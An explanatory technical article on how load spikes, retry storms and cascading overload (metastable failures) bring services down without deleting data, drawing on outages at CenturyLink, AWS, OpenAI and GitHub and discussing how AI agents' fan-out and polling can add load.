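# How AI agents can cause outages without deleting anything: load spikes, retry storms, cache flushes and cascading failovers

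## How a system can fail when nothing has been deleted

A computer service can stop working while its data is intact and its machines are running. This happens when work reaches the machines faster than they can finish it, and the outage can continue for hours after the event that triggered it has ended. Operators of large systems have long dealt with such failures, but AI agents add a new way of starting them. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by running commands and calling other programs. If it has permission to restart servers or start large jobs, it can bring a service down without deleting anything.

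A December 2018 outage in the United States shows the pattern in a telephone network, with no AI involved. The telecommunications company CenturyLink ran long-distance fibre-optic networks whose nodes, the switching points where lines meet, exchanged short management messages called packets. Early on December 27, a switching module in Denver generated four malformed packets. Nodes usually discard such packets at once. *Summary of CenturyLink's December 27, 2018 outage* (2019) explains that these four survived because they had a valid header and checksum, which made them look genuine, an address that directed them to every connected device, and no expiry time. Each node that received one sent it to all its neighbours, including the node it had come from, and the neighbours did the same. The copies multiplied until they used up the nodes' processing power, and the nodes could no longer route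 ordinary traffic.

The outage lasted almost 37 hours and affected as many as 22 million customers in 39 states, according to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which investigated it. About 17 million lacked reliable access to 911, the emergency number, and at least 886 emergency calls never arrived. TelecomTV's *FCC issues report on CenturyLink network outage* (2019) reprints these figures. The investigators knew of no harm to life or property, according to the opening of the report, which Donelan (2019), in *FCC*, copied to a mailing list of network operators. Authorities in Washington State later reported greater harm. The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *State regulators fine CenturyLink more than $1.3 million for 911 outage* puts the number of failed emergency calls in that state alone at 13,000 or more. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's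 *Testimony to UTC highlights CenturyLink’s history of outages, impacts on Washingtonians* describes testimony about a man with lasting health problems after delayed treatment.

CenturyLink's engineers removed the faulty module at 21:02 on the first day, but the outage continued. The packets already in the network kept replicating without the module, according to The Register's *How four rotten packets broke CenturyLink's network for 37 hours* (2019), which draws on the FCC's report. The flood had also cut the engineers off from the nodes. It took them another three hours to begin reaching the nodes, and they did not have a view of the whole network again until 11:30 the next morning.

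### Load, capacity and useful work

A request is one piece of work that a program, the client, asks a service to do, such as connecting a call or looking up a record. Load is the work that arrives per second, and capacity is the most work the service can complete per second. Utilisation is load divided by capacity, so a service that can complete 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 runs at 70%. Some requests take more work than others, so counting them can mislead. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a study of outages at cloud companies and smaller firms, therefore measures load and capacity in units of work. A system with a capacity of 100 units a second can serve 100 requests a second that need one unit each, or 50 that need two. If each request starts to need twice as much work, load doubles even though the number of requests stays the same.

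When requests arrive faster than a service can complete them, the surplus waits in a queue. Suppose a service that can complete 1,000 requests a second receives 1,200 a second for one minute. The queue grows by 200 requests every second and reaches 12,000, so a request that arrives at the end of the minute waits twelve seconds. Most clients have a timeout, a fixed period after which they abandon a request. If the timeout is three seconds, every request that arrives after the first fifteen seconds will time out, because more than 3,000 requests are already ahead of it. The service takes requests in order, so it still does the work for requests that clients have abandoned.

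Throughput, the rate at which the service completes work, stays at its maximum of 1,000 a second. But goodput, the rate at which it completes work in time to be useful, falls to zero because no client is still waiting for the answers. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls this condition "Up, but down" in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*. The service would look healthy on a monitoring screen that showed only throughput.

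If the load in this example drops to 700 requests a second after the minute ends, the service recovers on its own. It then has spare capacity of 300 requests a second, so it clears the queue in 40 seconds. Ordinary overload ends like this, soon after its cause. In *Modeling Metastability*, Haeberlen (2025) contrasts this with systems whose output does not recover once the shock has passed, which is what happened at CenturyLink.

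Recovery also depends on the control plane, which configures, schedules and scales the parts of a large system that serve users. Operators need it to make repairs, so overloading it disrupts the service and also keeps them from fixing it. CenturyLink's flood of packets travelled over the channel that the nodes used for management traffic, and engineers could not reach the nodes while it lasted.

### How an agent acts on a system

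An agent interacts with a live system through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a server command or a request to a cloud provider's API. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and chooses its next call. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it.

Action-level gating is a safeguard that checks each call an agent proposes before it runs. A set of rules, a second model or both can allow the call, block it or ask a person. This suits commands whose text shows the danger, such as one that erases a database. A restart is harder to judge because its effect depends on how heavily the servers are loaded. If an agent restarts one of ten servers that share a load evenly at 50% utilisation, the other nine rise to about 56%. At 95% utilisation, the same restart pushes the other nine to about 106%,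 and a queue begins to grow.

### Stable, vulnerable and failed states

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave a common description to outages that engineers had known by many names, including retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion. Its examples came from Facebook. The paper defines a metastable failure as an overload that persists after its trigger, the event that first overloaded the system, has gone. The overload continues because of a sustaining effect, a feedback loop in which overload produces the conditions for more overload. The loop is often between components that each behave sensibly alone.

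The framework has three states. In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system handles its normal load, but a large enough trigger would start a failure it could not recover from by itself. In the metastable failure state, the system is permanently overloaded and its goodput is very low.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how a service moves from the second state to the third with an example that has a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a load of 700. Interference from a background process cuts the capacity to 600. Requests time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. The interference, which an operator would call the cause, then stops, and capacity returns to 1,000. The load still exceeds capacity by 400 requests a second, so requests keep timing out, clients keep resending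 them, and the outage continues.

A trigger can add load, as when a celebrity's post draws a crowd, or remove capacity, as when a rack of servers fails. Many triggers are harmless, because overload begins only if the added load and the lost capacity together use up the system's spare capacity. The service in the example had 300 requests a second to spare, so it could have lost 200 without harm, but it lost 400.

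The amplification that follows also takes two forms. In workload amplification, the load grows beyond what users are asking for because clients send more requests or each request takes more work to serve. In capacity degradation, the amount of work the system can do shrinks, or stays low when it should have recovered. Either kind of trigger can lead to either form, and both forms can occur at once.

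Huang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Twitter, use the company's internal data to describe capacity degradation there. On a busy day, engineers ran a routine peak-load test on a core service that had been running for years. The extra requests lengthened the queue. Waiting requests occupy memory, so garbage collection, which finds and frees memory a program no longer needs, had more to search through and took processor time from the requests. This slowed the requests and made the queue grow again. At 83 minutes into the record, operators began load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the system can complete the rest, and they shed more at 106 minutes. The load fell to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the queue was still over 50% longer than it had been then. The success rate stayed below the company's target until the operators restarted the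 service.

Brooker thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of their idea, since people in control engineering, operations research and health care have long known about similar problems. But he accepts their main practical point, that the root cause is the loop and not the trigger. Many different triggers can start the same loop, so an organisation that fixes only the last trigger is still vulnerable to the others.

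### Why removing the trigger does not restore service

Huang and colleagues put the boundary between the stable and the vulnerable state into a formula:

stable threshold = normal capacity ÷ (largest workload amplification × largest capacity degradation)

Below this threshold, even the worst amplification cannot keep the system overloaded once the trigger is gone. In the example with 700 requests a second, repeated requests could double the load and the overload did not reduce capacity, so the threshold is 1,000 ÷ (2 × 1) = 500. The normal load of 700 was above it, so the service was vulnerable even while it was running well. If the overload had also halved the capacity, the threshold would have been 250.

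These outages confuse operators because returning to normal traffic is not enough to ensure recovery. To be certain of it, they must bring user demand below 500 requests a second, even though the same service was handling 700 a second an hour earlier. Huang and colleagues observe that engineers who don't understand the loop have trouble knowing how far to reduce the load, which leads to long repairs and extra measures such as server reboots. Operators can also raise the threshold by adding capacity or limiting the amplification. If clients may repeat a request at most twice, they can at most triple the load. With no limit on repeats, the system has no stable region.

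CenturyLink's network was in much the same position, although Huang and colleagues did not study that incident. Its packets had no expiry time, so nothing limited the number of copies. Dividing any capacity by an unbounded factor gives a threshold of zero, so no reduction in customers' calls would have ended the flood. The engineers had to stop the packets at the nodes.

A system above the threshold may still not fail. Amplification takes time to build up, partly because clients wait for their timeouts before repeating a request, so a trigger that ends early enough does no lasting damage. The service in the example can absorb amplification of up to 1,000 ÷ 700, or about 1.43. It recovers if repeated requests have raised the load to 950 when the lost capacity returns, but not if they have raised it to 1,050.

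A laboratory test by Huang and colleagues shows how fine the line can be. They ran a database, copied across three servers, at about 6,200 successful requests a second, with clients that timed out after three seconds and repeated each request up to four times. Then they restricted the processor of the main server for a few seconds:

| Cut in processor time | Duration | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
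| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 a second | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 a second | did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 a second | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 a second | recovered |

In the run that failed, clients ended up sending around 20,000 requests a second, and goodput fell by about 90%, to 600 requests a second. The system did not recover in the 500 seconds that the researchers watched it. A difference of two percentage points of processor time, or of one second, separated a brief slowdown from a lasting outage. These numbers come from one small installation, and the threshold will differ in others. But anyone forecasting the effect of such an action would need to know the system's load, its timeouts and the length of the disturbance fairly precisely.

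### Why operators accept the vulnerable state

The simplest protection would be to keep load below the stable threshold at all times, but this is expensive. If amplification can multiply load by three, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second is safe only below 333, so its owner has to pay for three times the capacity it uses.

Common ways of saving money can make a system more vulnerable to overload. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent results, which answers 90% of requests. The service can now handle 3,000 requests a second, because only a tenth of them reach the database, and the operator will naturally take on more users. The service then depends on the cache, because losing it would send the database up to ten times as many requests as it can handle.

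Charapko, who worked on both the 2021 and the 2022 papers, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024) that avoiding the vulnerable state is impossible for some systems and costly for the rest. Charapko advises understanding a system's workloads, making the system resistant to triggers and protecting its weak components. Brooker points to the incentives inside companies. A team that watches its daily error rate will see it improve after letting clients retry failed requests more often, and will count the change as a success. The same change can turn a small fault into a lasting outage, but the team won't see that risk in the daily error rate until the outage happens.

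Operators also don't usually know how vulnerable their systems are. In a large system, the amplification depends on details such as message size and the delay in another service. Huang and colleagues describe the choice of how much vulnerability to accept as a best guess. Bronson and colleagues found metastable failures much easier to explain afterwards than to predict, and in 2021 they considered it an open problem to design systems that withstand unknown ones.

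### What public incident reports show

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller organisations to find out how often such failures occur outside Facebook. They looked for a temporary trigger, a loop that kept the damage going after the trigger ended, and the repairs that metastable failures tend to need, above all heavy load shedding. The reports varied in detail, so the researchers had to use judgement, and they marked several cases as only plausible because the description left the loop unclear.

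The paper reports 22 failures at 11 organisations, but its published table lists 21 failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Adding the Twitter case, which rests on internal data and is not in the table, gives both totals.

The paper reports that the outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.53 hours, most commonly four to ten hours. The longest was at IBM in June 2021. But the table also contains two shorter entries, of 1.15 hours and about ten minutes. The ten-minute case does not fit the list well, because the system was in the stable state by the framework's definition. It was running at 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered by itself when the trigger ended.

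About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, which the researchers take to include faulty configuration changes, faulty code releases and unnoticed bugs. Load spikes contributed to about 35% of incidents, and 45% of incidents had more than one trigger. A trigger can stay hidden for days, as it did in a 2021 Azure outage. Engineers rushed out new code on the Friday before a holiday weekend, and a bug in it made background tasks use more processor time. Traffic was low, so the lost capacity did no visible harm until users returned after the holiday and the system was overwhelmed. A check at the time of the release, or even a day later, could have found the service working normally.

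Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. Operators shed load directly in over 55% of the cases, and in others they restarted machines to clear the queues or changed a policy that was contributing to the feedback loop. Some repairs contributed to later failures. After an outage in 2013, engineers at the music service Spotify added detailed logging to their error-handling code to see what had gone wrong. In the next overload, that logging increased the work needed to handle each repeated request, which added to the load.

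All these percentages rest on about twenty incidents, so a single case moves them by roughly five points. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable, which is also a small count, but it suggests that the pattern is a regular part of the worst failures even at a company with long experience of preventing them. A later AWS outage, on October 20, 2025, lasted over 15 hours. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) traced it to a timing fault in the system that translates names into network addresses, from which failures spread through dependent services. InfoQ (2025) reported that the repairs include a limit on incoming work based on queue length.

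The way incidents were selected limits the survey more than their small number does. Companies publish reports on failures that their customers notice, so the survey shows that metastable failures happen in many kinds of organisation and can be severe. It can't be used to estimate their share of all outages, and the typical duration it finds is probably too long for the class as a whole. The class also includes milder failures, such as the overload at Twitter, which set off internal alerts but came nowhere near a public outage.

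## Load spikes: ordinary work that uses up spare capacity

Many routine jobs add load to a system without changing anything its users rely on. A backfill recomputes or copies old records, for instance to fill a new column in a database. A load test sends artificial requests to find out how many a service can handle. An analyst may run twenty database queries in parallel to finish sooner, and an engineer may install software that collects measurements from every machine. Any of these jobs can bring a service down if it uses a shared component with little spare capacity.

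### How delay grows as spare capacity shrinks

Requests have to wait even when a service can handle more than it receives, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The simplest result in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion:

mean time in system = 1 ÷ (capacity − load)

For a service with a capacity of 100 requests a second, the formula gives these values:

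| Load | Mean time in system | Mean number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a second | 20 milliseconds | 1 |
| 90 a second | 100 milliseconds | 9 |
| 99 a second | 1 second | 99 |

Between 50 and 99 requests a second, the load doubles and the delay grows fiftyfold.

Suppose the same backfill command adds nine requests a second whenever it runs, on a service that can handle 100. At night, when users send 50 a second, the backfill raises the mean response time from 20 to 24 milliseconds, and nobody notices. At midday, when users send 90, it raises the mean from 100 milliseconds to a full second. If users send 95, the total of 104 exceeds capacity, so the queue grows by four requests every second for as long as the job runs. After an hour, 14,400 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 144 seconds.

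Some requests take much longer than the mean. If clients time out after three seconds, about 5% of requests fail at a load of 99 requests per second, and almost none fail at 90. Clients that retry the failed requests can then push the load past capacity.

The formula assumes that the service handles one request at a time, that requests arrive at random, and that the time each one needs varies at random, with many short requests and a few long ones. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that the load stays constant, below capacity, long enough for the queue to settle. Real services depart from all of these assumptions. If every request needed exactly the same amount of work, the mean delay at 99 requests a second would be about half a second. Requests that come in bursts wait longer than the formula predicts. Servers that share one queue keep delays short until they are closer to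 their limit, but delays then rise more steeply. The queue also takes time to build up, several minutes at 99 requests a second. A job that ends after ten seconds may do no harm, and an engineer who checks on a longer job after ten seconds may see nothing wrong.

A load spike is more likely to cause an outage when a system is already busy. On August 26, 2026, a burst of events reached the database behind GitHub Actions, the code-hosting company's service for running automated jobs such as software tests. The burst came during the daily peak, when the database was already running near its limit. Queries slowed down, the database saturated, and for almost three hours jobs failed to start or started late (GitHub, 2026). GitHub does not give the size of the burst in its availability report for that month, but the database would probably have absorbed it at a quieter hour.

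GitHub also moved a third of the Actions jobs off a crowded cluster that month, which reduced peak processor use in a cache from 98% to 80%. Under the simple formula, that change would cut the mean delay to a tenth of what it was. GitHub expected the added spare capacity to last about three months.

### Which component runs out

A service can run out of processor time, memory, network connections or database capacity. The scarcest of these sets its limit, and operators may be watching a different one. *Life comes at you fast*, published on Surfing Complexity by Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about outages, gives an example. In April 2026 the social network Bluesky had recently started a new internal service, which sent fewer than three requests a second to the system that looks up posts, but some asked for 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once.

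The receiving system checked its cache for every post separately and in parallel, and each check needed a network connection. Each connection uses a numbered port on the machine, and the operating system keeps that port unavailable for about a minute after the connection closes. A standard Linux machine has about 28,000 ports for these connections. Bluesky's software kept up to 1,000 connections open for reuse, so a request for 15,000 posts needed 14,000 new ones. A second request of that size within the minute would exhaust the ports on such a machine. Bluesky ran short of ports on a Saturday, and the shortage contributed to an outage two days later. An engineer who looked only at the new service's request rate would have seen almost no load.

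Adding servers can also cause overload, because the new servers have to communicate with the existing ones. If every server in a group keeps a connection to every other, adding 10% more servers to a group of 1,000 increases the number of connections by 21%. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) names "a relatively small addition of capacity" as the trigger, though not the root cause, of an outage in Kinesis, its service for processing streams of data.

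More recently, on November 13, 2026, 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds saturated the telecommunications network of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*. Many websites routinely handle that rate, which is 200 to 250 attempts a second. The FAA halted flights nationwide. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, reports nearly 20,000 cancellations and says a newly installed router had overwhelmed the network. The head of the FAA later told Congress that technicians had installed the router on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

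### OpenAI, December 11, 2024

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines that Kubernetes manages. Each machine is called a node, and each cluster has its own control plane. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes what happened after engineers, trying to improve reliability, wrote new telemetry software to collect more information about the state of the control planes.

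The engineers tried the software in a test cluster on December 10 and saw no problems. The next day, between 14:51 and 15:20 Pacific time, an automatic process installed it in every cluster. A configuration mistake made every node send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in larger clusters. If the work per request grows in proportion to the number of nodes, the total work grows with the square of that number, so a cluster with fifty times as many nodes as the test cluster would generate 2,500 times the load. OpenAI reports that the test missed the problem because it appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

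Before the release, the engineers had checked that the software would not take too much processor time or memory from running services, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

Users' requests can mostly continue without the control plane, but OpenAI's services looked up each other's addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS), which depended on it. Each node kept copies of recent answers, so the services kept working while these expired over about 20 minutes. The installation continued during that time because the engineers were monitoring the health of the services and had too little monitoring of the clusters themselves. Once the copies had expired, the services could no longer find each other, and their new lookups added to the load on the control plane.

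Alerts went off at 15:13, and the engineers had identified the cause by 15:16, when users began to notice errors. They only needed to remove the telemetry software, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They tried three approaches at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control plane, and giving it more computing power. The first cluster recovered at 16:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 19:38. Some clusters needed further manual work because many services were downloading files at once as they restarted.

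This outage differs from a metastable failure because its trigger was still running. The engineers knew the trigger, but the overload had cut them off from the controls, as happened at CenturyLink.

### Amazon Web Services, December 7, 2021

AWS runs most of its services and all of its customers' programs on a main network. A separate internal network carries monitoring, internal DNS and parts of the control plane for its rented servers. Networking devices connect the two. According to AWS (2021), an automated process began changing the capacity of one service on the main network at 07:30 Pacific time. Many programs on the internal network reacted unexpectedly by opening a large number of new connections. AWS does not explain why they reacted this way.

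The connections overwhelmed the devices between the networks. Messages took longer to get through, so programs tried to connect again, which prolonged the congestion. These programs had a well-tested method for waiting longer between attempts, but a hidden fault kept it from working properly. The code had run safely for many years, though not under the conditions that this scaling action created.

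The congestion also cut off the operators' live monitoring data. They worked from logs, saw DNS errors, and moved DNS traffic away from the congested devices by 09:28. This helped several services but did not clear the congestion. The tools for installing changes also ran on the internal network, which slowed the repair. The operators worked cautiously because many customers' programs were still running normally and a hasty change could have disrupted them. They separated the heaviest sources of traffic, turned some services off and added network capacity. The devices recovered fully at 14:22, almost seven hours after the start.

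Existing servers kept running throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones until 14:40. Some services took longer to recover because they had backlogs to clear or damaged servers to replace. AWS switched off the scaling process that had triggered the event and said it had enough capacity to do without it in the near term.

### How agents add load

Engineers and conventional automation started both of these outages. An agent with the same permissions could start the same jobs, and the way agents work can produce extra load even when each action is small.

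An agent can divide a task among many copies of itself that work in parallel, which engineers call fan-out. A manager who asks an agent to check 5,000 customer records may expect it to run one query at a time, but the agent starts fifty workers. If each worker sends a query, waits for the answer and then takes five seconds to choose its next step, together they send almost ten queries a second. A service that can handle 100 queries a second and already receives 90 would then have almost no spare capacity left.

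Workers that wait for each answer before sending the next query do less harm than the queueing formula predicts, because the formula assumes that requests keep arriving however slow the service becomes. Fifty such workers can never have more than fifty queries outstanding, which is half a second of work for this service, and they send queries less often as it slows down. This protection disappears if the workers give up after a timeout and resend their queries, or if the agent starts more workers when progress is slow.

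Agents also poll, which means they repeatedly check whether a job they started has finished. Suppose agents start one job every second, each job takes a minute, and the agents check every unfinished job every five seconds. At any time 60 jobs are in progress, so the agents make 12 checks a second. If the system slows down until each job takes ten minutes, the number of jobs in progress rises to 600 and the agents make 120 checks a second. When the checks go to the same system that runs the jobs, they slow it further, which leads to more checks.

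*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied how malicious customers could waste a software provider's resources. In one test, an agent waiting for a background process that kept changing increased its calls from five to 200, the most the test allowed. The researchers deliberately created those conditions, so the result doesn't show how often agents over-check in normal use.

Unrelated agents can also cause a spike by running on the same schedule. If 3,600 agents each run one query an hour at random times, they add an average of one query a second. If their owners all schedule them for the start of the hour, 3,600 queries arrive at once. A service that can handle 100 queries a second and normally receives 90 has only 10 a second to spare, so it needs six minutes to clear them. A user whose request arrives just behind them waits 36 seconds. Someone reviewing any one agent would see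 nothing unusual, because it runs only one query an hour.

### What GitHub attributes to agents

GitHub's reports from 2026 describe a steep rise in everyday load more than a series of sudden spikes. In an April post, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, says the company began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale (GitHub, 2026). He names software development by agents as the main driver of the growth and dates the sharp acceleration to the second half of December 2025. One pull request (a proposal to add a change to a project) can involve file storage, permission checks, search, notifications and several databases, so more pull requests put pressure on many components at once.

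*The Pragmatic Engineer's The Pulse* questions whether this growth is enough to explain GitHub's problems. It cites GitHub figures showing an increase of about 3.5 times over two years, much of it recent, which is far less than the company's unlabelled charts had suggested. Hochstein is more sympathetic in *Surfing Complexity*, and expects that GitHub can't solve the problem by adding machines alone. Engineers will probably have to redesign parts of the system, which will take time, and each outage will pull them away from that work.

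Fedorov does not blame agents for either of the two April incidents that prompted the post. One was a software fault, unrelated to load, that undid earlier changes when developers merged their work. In the other, a search system became overloaded, and GitHub suspected an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The August outages were more closely related to growth. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) describes that outage and one on August 6 as capacity failures. The August 6 outage began when engineers installed a routine update that briefly reduced capacity at one site. The remaining sites were too close to their limits to take over its traffic.

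On August 17, GitHub's traffic reached a new peak, and a helper program that handles network traffic for one of its services reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub uses autoscaling, which adds copies of a program as load rises, but it found that the autoscaling rule monitored only the main service, not the helper. The overload spread to the load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, and logins began to fail across many products. Repeated requests then increased traffic to one login service about tenfold. The outage lasted more than seven and a half hours.

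Hochstein explains in Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* why such rules are hard to get right. A common rule adds servers when processor use is high. But a program waiting for slow replies from elsewhere may use little processor time and still be unable to accept more work, as happened at the messaging company Slack in 2021. Hochstein also warns that the faulty rule isn't the whole explanation, because if a flaw in one component were enough to take down the system, it would have been down already. The outage also required the new traffic peak, the limits of the load balancers and the repeated requests.

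GitHub has not said who or what sent the extra traffic on August 17 or the burst on August 26. In its August post, it pointed to general growth, with developers and their tools recording 2.9 billion commits (saved changes) a month, up from 1.4 billion in April. Since Fedorov had already named agents as the main driver of growth, they probably helped use up the spare capacity. But GitHub has not published their share of the load or traced either incident to them.

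The role of crawlers is even less clear. Crawlers, or scrapers, are programs that collect web pages in bulk, sometimes to supply AI systems. They can put a heavy load on servers because they request many pages that few people visit and that a cache is unlikely to hold. Hochstein lists scrapers among the changes in traffic on August 17, but GitHub's August post and monthly report do not mention them. In December 2025, GitHub had a severe spike in traffic, mainly to its search functions, that did not affect logged-in users. Either a crawler or an attack could produce that pattern.

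Growth also increases the harm a single job can do. A service that can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 45 can take on the backfill from the earlier example with almost no added delay. If its normal load doubles, as GitHub's commits did in four months, the same backfill raises the mean delay from a tenth of a second to one second. GitHub added more than three million processor cores to keep up, but it had not scaled the helper program that failed on August 17 to match.

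## Retry storms: repeated requests that keep a service down

When a request fails, most programs send it again. This usually works because most failures are brief, such as a dropped connection or a server restart. But if the request failed because the service was overloaded, sending it again adds to the overload. Engineers call an overload made worse by repeated requests a retry storm. Repeated requests contributed to GitHub's August 17 outage and sustained many of the failures that Huang and colleagues collected.

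### How the loop builds

Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and receives 600 new ones. Its clients wait three seconds for an answer and then send the request again, up to four attempts in all. A short burst of traffic has just ended and left 5,000 requests in the queue. If no client retried, the spare capacity of 400 requests a second would clear the queue in 12.5 seconds. With retries, the queue grows:

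| Time since the burst | Requests arriving | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 seconds | 600 a second | 3,800 |
| 3 to 6 seconds | 1,200 a second | 4,400 |
| 6 to 9 seconds | 1,800 a second | 6,800 |
| 9 to 12 seconds | 2,400 a second | 11,000 |

A request that arrives just after the burst would wait five seconds, so its client times out after three and sends a second copy. The first copy stays in the queue, and the service still processes it. For the first three seconds the queue shrinks, because none of the new requests has timed out yet. Then second attempts arrive alongside new requests, and the queue starts to grow. Requests behind them wait longer, so more clients time out and send third and fourth attempts.

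After nine seconds, each call produces four requests. New calls still use only 60% of capacity, but the total load is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity, and the queue grows by 1,400 requests every second. The burst's own requests would also time out and add more load, which the table leaves out. With four attempts per call, the stable threshold is 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 new requests a second, so this service was vulnerable at 600. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) models the same loop mathematically as its main example.

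A service can also reject requests when it is full, which keeps the queue short but doesn't stop the retries. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large systems, describes a service that rejects everything above 10,000 requests a second. Clients send 10,100 a second, so it rejects 100. A second later, they retry those 100 and send 10,100 new ones, so the service rejects 200, then 300 the next second, and so on.

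In that example each call makes at most ten attempts, so the growth eventually stops. Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025), in *RetryGuard*, derive a formula for the level it reaches:

share of requests refused = (1 − capacity ÷ new requests)^(1 ÷ attempts)

In Google's example, the share of requests refused is (1 − 10,000 ÷ 10,100)^(1/10), or about 0.63. The service ends up receiving about 27,000 requests a second and refusing 17,000 of them, although new requests exceed its capacity by only 1%.

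Refusing requests uses capacity that the service could spend answering them. Suppose the service can answer 10,000 requests a second when it refuses none, and a refusal takes a tenth as much work as an answer. Even if new requests fall to 9,000 a second, the service can remain overloaded because retries bring the total to about 79,000. It would then spend three quarters of its capacity on refusals and answer only about 2,400 requests a second. If the retries stopped, it could answer all 9,000. For an outage like this, Google advises operators to drastically reduce the load, or remove it, until the retries stop.

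### How retries multiply across layers

Large services often work in tiers. A web server calls a login service, which calls a database, and each caller may retry. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, define the retry amplification factor as the number of requests a service receives divided by the number it would receive without retries. If each attempt fails with probability p and the caller retries up to n times, the factor for one tier is:

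retry amplification factor = 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ = (1 − p^(n+1)) ÷ (1 − p)

The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. If half of all attempts fail and the caller retries up to three times, the factor is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. When d tiers in a row follow the same policy, the load on the last one can grow by up to this factor raised to the power d. With three retries per tier, the formula gives:

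| Share of attempts that fail | One tier | Upper bound for three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 30% | 1.42 | 2.85 |
| 50% | 1.875 | 6.59 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 40.7 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

The formula treats the failure rate as fixed. During an overload, retries cause more failures, so a service can move down the table without any further outside cause.

Mehan and Saluja also searched 200 popular open-source projects, written mainly in Python, to see how programmers configure retries. They detected retry code in 23 projects, which contained 113 retry settings in production code. Only one setting randomised the delay between attempts, and 35 had no delay. Of the 73 that specified a maximum number of retries, 32 allowed more than five. None of the 23 projects coordinated retries between services.

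The sample is uneven, since one project supplied 23 of the 113 settings. The researchers also checked 30 of the projects in which the search had found nothing, and ten of them contained retry code.

The researchers then simulated a chain of five services running at half their capacity. In the worst scenario, a network fault made 60% of requests fail at each of the last three services. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With the usually recommended approach of three retries at increasing, randomised delays, only 41.5% did. Retries also lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points in two milder scenarios. The retries took queue places that new requests needed, and many used processing time before failing again.

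For the worst scenario, the formula predicted an amplification of 10.30, but the simulated load rose by a factor of only 1.34. This is mainly because the formula allows queues of any length, whereas the simulated queues rejected requests once they were full. The delays also spread out the retries, and the simulation ended before the load reached the steady level the formula describes. The formula is therefore a useful upper limit but a poor forecast. Even the smaller increase was enough to cut the success rate by a quarter.

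### An overloaded language-model server

Retries can easily overload a language model server because a single call can keep it busy for seconds. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three open models on vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server. They used one graphics processor and prompts of about 12,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. The server could complete 2.78 calls a second with Qwen2.5-7B, the model they studied most closely.

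Calls arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second pulse, when they arrived at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds. When retries were on, they waited up to three seconds and tried again, making at most four attempts per call.

During the pulse, the load beyond what the server could complete was 1.7 times its capacity. After 107 seconds, the queue held about 182 seconds of work, so a call arriving then could not get an answer before its timeout. But the server had 40% of its capacity free again, enough to clear the queue in about 455 seconds.

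With retries off, the server recovered 480 to 540 seconds after the pulse, much as this arithmetic predicts. With retries on, it did not recover in the 12 minutes that the researchers kept the load at 60%, and no call that arrived in that time received an answer. The server completed work at 95% to 98% of its capacity throughout, but the clients had already stopped waiting for the results. Requests arrived at about 2.4 times capacity because every call made all four attempts. The other two models failed in the same way.

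The server was still working on requests from clients that had left, so the researchers changed the set-up to make vLLM stop work on a request when its client disconnected. This helped when retries were off, and Qwen2.5-7B recovered after 360 seconds. But with retries on, none of the models recovered, and they answered only 12% to 38% of the calls that arrived after the pulse.

The researchers' traces of Qwen2.5-7B suggest why. Each retry joined the back of a queue that held about two minutes' worth of attempts. The retry moved forward mainly because requests ahead of it timed out and vLLM cancelled them. Retries that ran at all typically started less than half a second before their own two-minute timeout. The server began to read the prompt, the client gave up, and the next retry went to the back of the queue.

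As a result, the server finished less than 1% of what it could have finished in the same time. It spent 79% to 85% of its work on prompts on requests that it later cancelled. A quarter to a half of that wasted work was already on the graphics processor when the request was cancelled, so vLLM could not stop it. The retries also could not reuse the work done for earlier attempts.

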